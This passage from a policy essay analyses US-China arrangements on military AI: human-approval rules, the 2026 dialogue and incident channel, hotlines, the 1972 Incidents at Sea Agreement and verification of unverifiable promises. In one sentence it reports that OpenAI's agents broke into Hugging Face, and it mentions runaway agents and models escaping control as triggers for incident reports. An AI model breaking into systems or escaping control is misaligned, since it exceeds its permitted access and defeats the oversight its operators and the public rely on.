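|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Slight loss from slower fielding, perhaps offset by more reliable weapons | Lowers the risk from new autonomous weapons, but much less for exempt ones that defend drones |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Almost none while submarines stay hidden | Lowers it a great deal, if people have time to question a warning |
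| New models within 30 days, for any lawful use | Some gain if the models work and Beijing notices | Raises it, because testers have less time |
| A supplier's ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Slight loss, or a larger one if the military loses a leading model | Lowers it slightly, since the supplier can't see breaches and the military can switch |
| Export controls on chips | Prolongs a lead but makes waiting look worse to China | No direct effect, though a more fearful rival may raise its alert level |

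A rule requiring human approval can stop working as a safeguard even if its wording never changes, so anyone relying on one should find out how long each approval takes. Twenty officers working eight-hour shifts have almost ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets a day. If the software proposes 10,000 a day and the staff doesn't grow, they have less than one minute for each target, barely enough to read the software's own summary.

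## Judging agreements between rival powers

Some of the danger comes from how American and Chinese forces react to each other. Reducing that part takes an agreement between them, because an American rule that gives officers time to check a target does not slow down a Chinese drone.

Rivals can want such an agreement without trusting each other, because they don't compete over everything. If American software finds Chinese ships faster, China loses roughly what the United States gains. But if two patrol drones start shooting because of a software fault, neither government gains anything. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that a government could easily misread a cyber incident involving AI as intentional escalation, and American officials have the same reason to worry about this.

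Rivals' shared interest in avoiding accidents is limited, because a state that wants its rival to keep away may find the risk of an accident useful. Chinese officials have long suspected that safety arrangements at sea mainly make American forces more comfortable operating near China's coast, and they would rather those forces left. The two countries can therefore agree more easily about software that escapes everyone's control than about patrols that Beijing is trying to discourage.

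### Limiting forces or explaining them

Arms control limits the weapons a state may have or use, and it usually needs verification, a way to check that the other side is complying. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. A side that secretly kept its missiles would have gained a real advantage.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or notification, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. It doesn't limit either side's forces, so there is less to gain from cheating and less need for inspectors. Lonergan classifies the 2026 arrangements between Washington and Beijing as confidence-building measures because they don't restrain either country's AI, change the balance between the two countries or include any means of enforcement. Critics who complain that the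 arrangements won't slow China down are judging them by the standards of arms control.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the two countries could add arms control measures, such as red lines and limits on releasing models, to their talks only after gradual confidence-building has restored some trust.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

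The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new round of talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

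The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings and intelligence behind it. The American nuclear review of 2022 included those too. China could run its missile-warning system entirely on AI without violating the statement. An American president who made the decision personally but based it on a chatbot's mistake would also be complying.

The Geneva talks lapsed when the US administration changed. The two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue, which Xiao (2026) finds remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks. Officials held a first session in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to the White House, the two governments announced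 a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

They described the deal differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

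"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both leaders agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The choice of term is mostly a matter of taste, but it could cause trouble in an emergency. An official who understood it as researchers do, to mean AI far beyond human ability, wouldn't report a mistake by an ordinary chatbot.

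The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting, as Lonergan quotes it, also said that AI "must be kept under human control". That is broader than the Lima wording, and vaguer, because it doesn't name a decision that a human has to make.

American officials have tried to limit the scope of the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. On the day Xi arrived at the White House, Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Associated Press, in Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). He has also said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. These statements rule out joint regulation for now, but a government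 that rejects regulation can still want a hotline.

### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

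Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI's security risks and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship "of strategic stability". The phrase describes relations in general, including trade, and isn't a promise about nuclear forces. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days earlier his government had tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

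The presidents' conversation was not the working session promised in the September texts. Five days after the summit, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described that session as set for November, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). The known results of the month are therefore general remarks by the two leaders and an intention to write a plan.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also held their first three-way meeting that day and discussed nuclear arms. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) described the meeting as a possible "quickly forgotten photo op".

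### What should trigger a message

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Bessent mentioned runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, also focuses on models that escape control. It calls for the two sides to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what happens to a side that fails to report one.

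A channel for reporting "AI incidents" requires countries to know that AI was involved, but in the first hour after a power grid fails or a drone fires, its owners may not know whether AI was responsible. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union suggests a better trigger, based on how dangerous an event might be, so that nobody has to establish the cause first. Each country promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to send a message if its warning systems detected unidentified objects in a way that could risk nuclear war.

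### Who sends it, and who answers

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that officials haven't said publicly who would staff the channel. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Chinese side as more interested in steadying the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. In 2026 the talks moved to Bessent and China's trade negotiators, who could probably handle a runaway commercial model but have no command over naval forces.

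A warning is useless if it doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a research rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time in an alert. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks before, but nobody had told the radar crews.

A hotline also depends on the other side answering. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone senior in Beijing. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Refusing a call is a way of showing anger, and another hotline won't change that. A written message to an office staffed around the clock might do better, since a duty officer can pass it on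 while the ministers aren't speaking. Washington and Moscow set up centres of this kind in 1987.

### How fast it has to arrive

The useful measure is the time until somebody who can stop the shooting has read the message:

total delay = time to notice + time to approve + time to send and translate + time to reach the commander

Suppose the four steps in sending a message between the two sides take 10, 60, 10 and 25 minutes, or 105 in all. The message arrives before the second exchange if crewed ships exchange fire once an hour, but after 210 exchanges if drones do so every 30 seconds. Cutting approval from 60 minutes to five would still allow 100 exchanges between drones. A channel can therefore help with crewed ships, but software that fires by itself needs limits that the two sides have agreed in advance.

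### Why the other side should believe it

Suppose an American drone has hit a Chinese patrol boat, and Beijing thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Washington reports a malfunction. If it really was an accident, there is a 95 per cent chance that Washington would send that message. If it was an attack, there is still a 60 per cent chance that Washington would send it, as a lie. The chance that it was an accident is then

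(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 61%

So the message raises Beijing's estimate of the chance that the attack was unintended only from 50 to 61 per cent. Now suppose Washington also grounds every drone of that type, which Chinese radar can confirm and which leaves a gap in American patrols. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that Washington would do this after a deliberate attack, Beijing's estimate rises to about 90 per cent.

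A message is also more convincing when it explains something the receiver can watch. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the new hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could see whether they went where Johnson had said.

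### The Chinese ship with a channel in place

A working channel to Beijing would have done little to stop American forces from preparing to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error. Until the final review, the officers involved thought the intelligence report was good, so they didn't know there was an AI incident to disclose.

Washington could have used the channel to ask what the ship was carrying. Beijing might have answered with shipping papers or offered an inspection in port, as it eventually did with the *Yinhe* in 1993. But asking would have hinted at what American officers had intercepted, and a guilty crew could have thrown the cargo overboard.

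The channel would have been most valuable if the boarding had gone ahead. Washington could have admitted the mistake within hours, released the ship and explained how the false report came about. Beijing would probably still have been furious, but it would have had less reason to think that the United States had begun stopping Chinese trade. This assumes that Washington would have counted an analyst's misplaced trust in a chatbot as an "SI incident". It also assumes that Washington would have been willing to describe the failure to a rival, even though the Pentagon wouldn't confirm the episode to reporters.

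The near miss raises a harder problem, because nothing obliged the United States to mention a boarding it had called off. A state will use the channel to report only the errors it knows about and is prepared to admit.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and each side's aircraft buzzed the other's ships. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

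The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required crews to keep a safe distance from ships they were watching, signal their movements with agreed codes, and avoid mock attacks such as aiming guns or missiles at the other side. It set no limit on the number of ships. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

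Serious incidents became much rarer. In October 1973, when another Arab–Israeli war brought large American and Soviet fleets into the eastern Mediterranean, the fleets followed each other for weeks without a clash. Relations between the superpowers were already improving in 1972, so the agreement wasn't the only cause. But the navies kept meeting after relations worsened at the end of the 1970s, which suggests that officers on both sides found the arrangement useful.

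It could do much less about a deliberate collision. In February 1988 Soviet ships intentionally rammed two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

The agreement worked without inspectors because a crew can see, and film, how close the other ship comes. Each navy could also retaliate in kind, so neither had much to gain from breaking the rules. China and the United States have similar arrangements, including a 1998 agreement on naval consultations and rules from 2014 for encounters at sea and in the air. These have been less reliable, partly because Beijing is willing to call off military talks. It cancelled several in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

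### Extending the rules to drones

In a 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement on the same model. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave, especially at sea and in the air. They hoped it would prevent accidents and make it easier to tell whether a person had intended what a machine did.

Such an agreement is attractive because it would govern behaviour that the other side can observe. A navy can see that a drone came within 50 metres of its ship without reading the drone's code. In the earlier example of two patrols whose replies grow 20 per cent stronger each time, the 20th reply is about 38 times as strong as the first blow. If both sides agreed that their software must stop after three replies and wait for a person, the strongest reply would be about 1.7 times as strong as the first blow. If one side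 ignored the limit, the other would know by the fourth reply.

Rivals can also exploit predictable rules. If Chinese commanders knew that American drones always turned away at 500 metres, they could drive them out of an area with a few cheap boats. A captain could use judgement, but software would follow the rule until somebody changed it. The agreement would therefore need something like the annual naval meetings, where each side could complain about such tricks and the rules could be adjusted.

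### Wider agreements on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding. An early version included human control of nuclear weapons, but the final text doesn't.

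China and Russia haven't joined the declaration. Most of the members are American allies and partners, so it mainly sets standards among states that were unlikely to fight each other. It may still help in a crisis over Taiwan if it makes Japan's or Australia's systems more reliable, since their forces could be operating beside American ones.

All three powers take part in the United Nations talks in Geneva, where governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. The talks run by consensus, so any participating government can block a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia voting against. The Geneva talks don't cover software that only supplies intelligence.

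### Promises that nobody can check

Sceptics object that an unverifiable promise changes nothing, and promises about AI are unusually hard to verify. An inspector who counts 20 missiles in the morning can be fairly sure that about 20 remain in the afternoon, but one who finds that a drone needs human approval learns less, because a software update could remove that requirement within hours. Showing inspectors the drone's code would also help the rival defeat it.

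Whether the objection succeeds depends on what a state gains by cheating. It has its own reasons to keep an unverified promise if

gain from secretly breaking it < added risk of disaster × loss from disaster

Suppose that automating nuclear launch adds one percentage point to the risk of an accidental war, which the state would count as a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss is then 10 units. A state with well-hidden submarines might gain only 3 units from automation, so it keeps its promise not to automate. If a state expects to lose its weapons in the first half-hour of a war, automation might be worth 30 units to it, and it breaks the promise.

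A state is therefore most likely to keep to the Lima statement if it had little wish to automate in the first place. If American tracking of Chinese missiles improved sharply, Beijing's promise would become less reliable just when it mattered more. The sceptics are largely right about this kind of promise, but much less so about rules for encounters between ships or drones, where the other side can see a breach and cheating gains little.

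Even a weaker promise might have some effect inside a government, because an official who opposes automated launch can point out that the country's leader affirmed the need for human control. Outsiders cannot easily measure this effect, and it would be stronger in Washington, where Congress can ask questions, than in Beijing.

The presence of military officers at the talks, or a message from either side about a minor incident, is better evidence that an agreement works than the summits and statements that people who overrate agreements tend to count. The most convincing evidence would be a report that embarrassed its sender and reached the other government before a journalist found the story.
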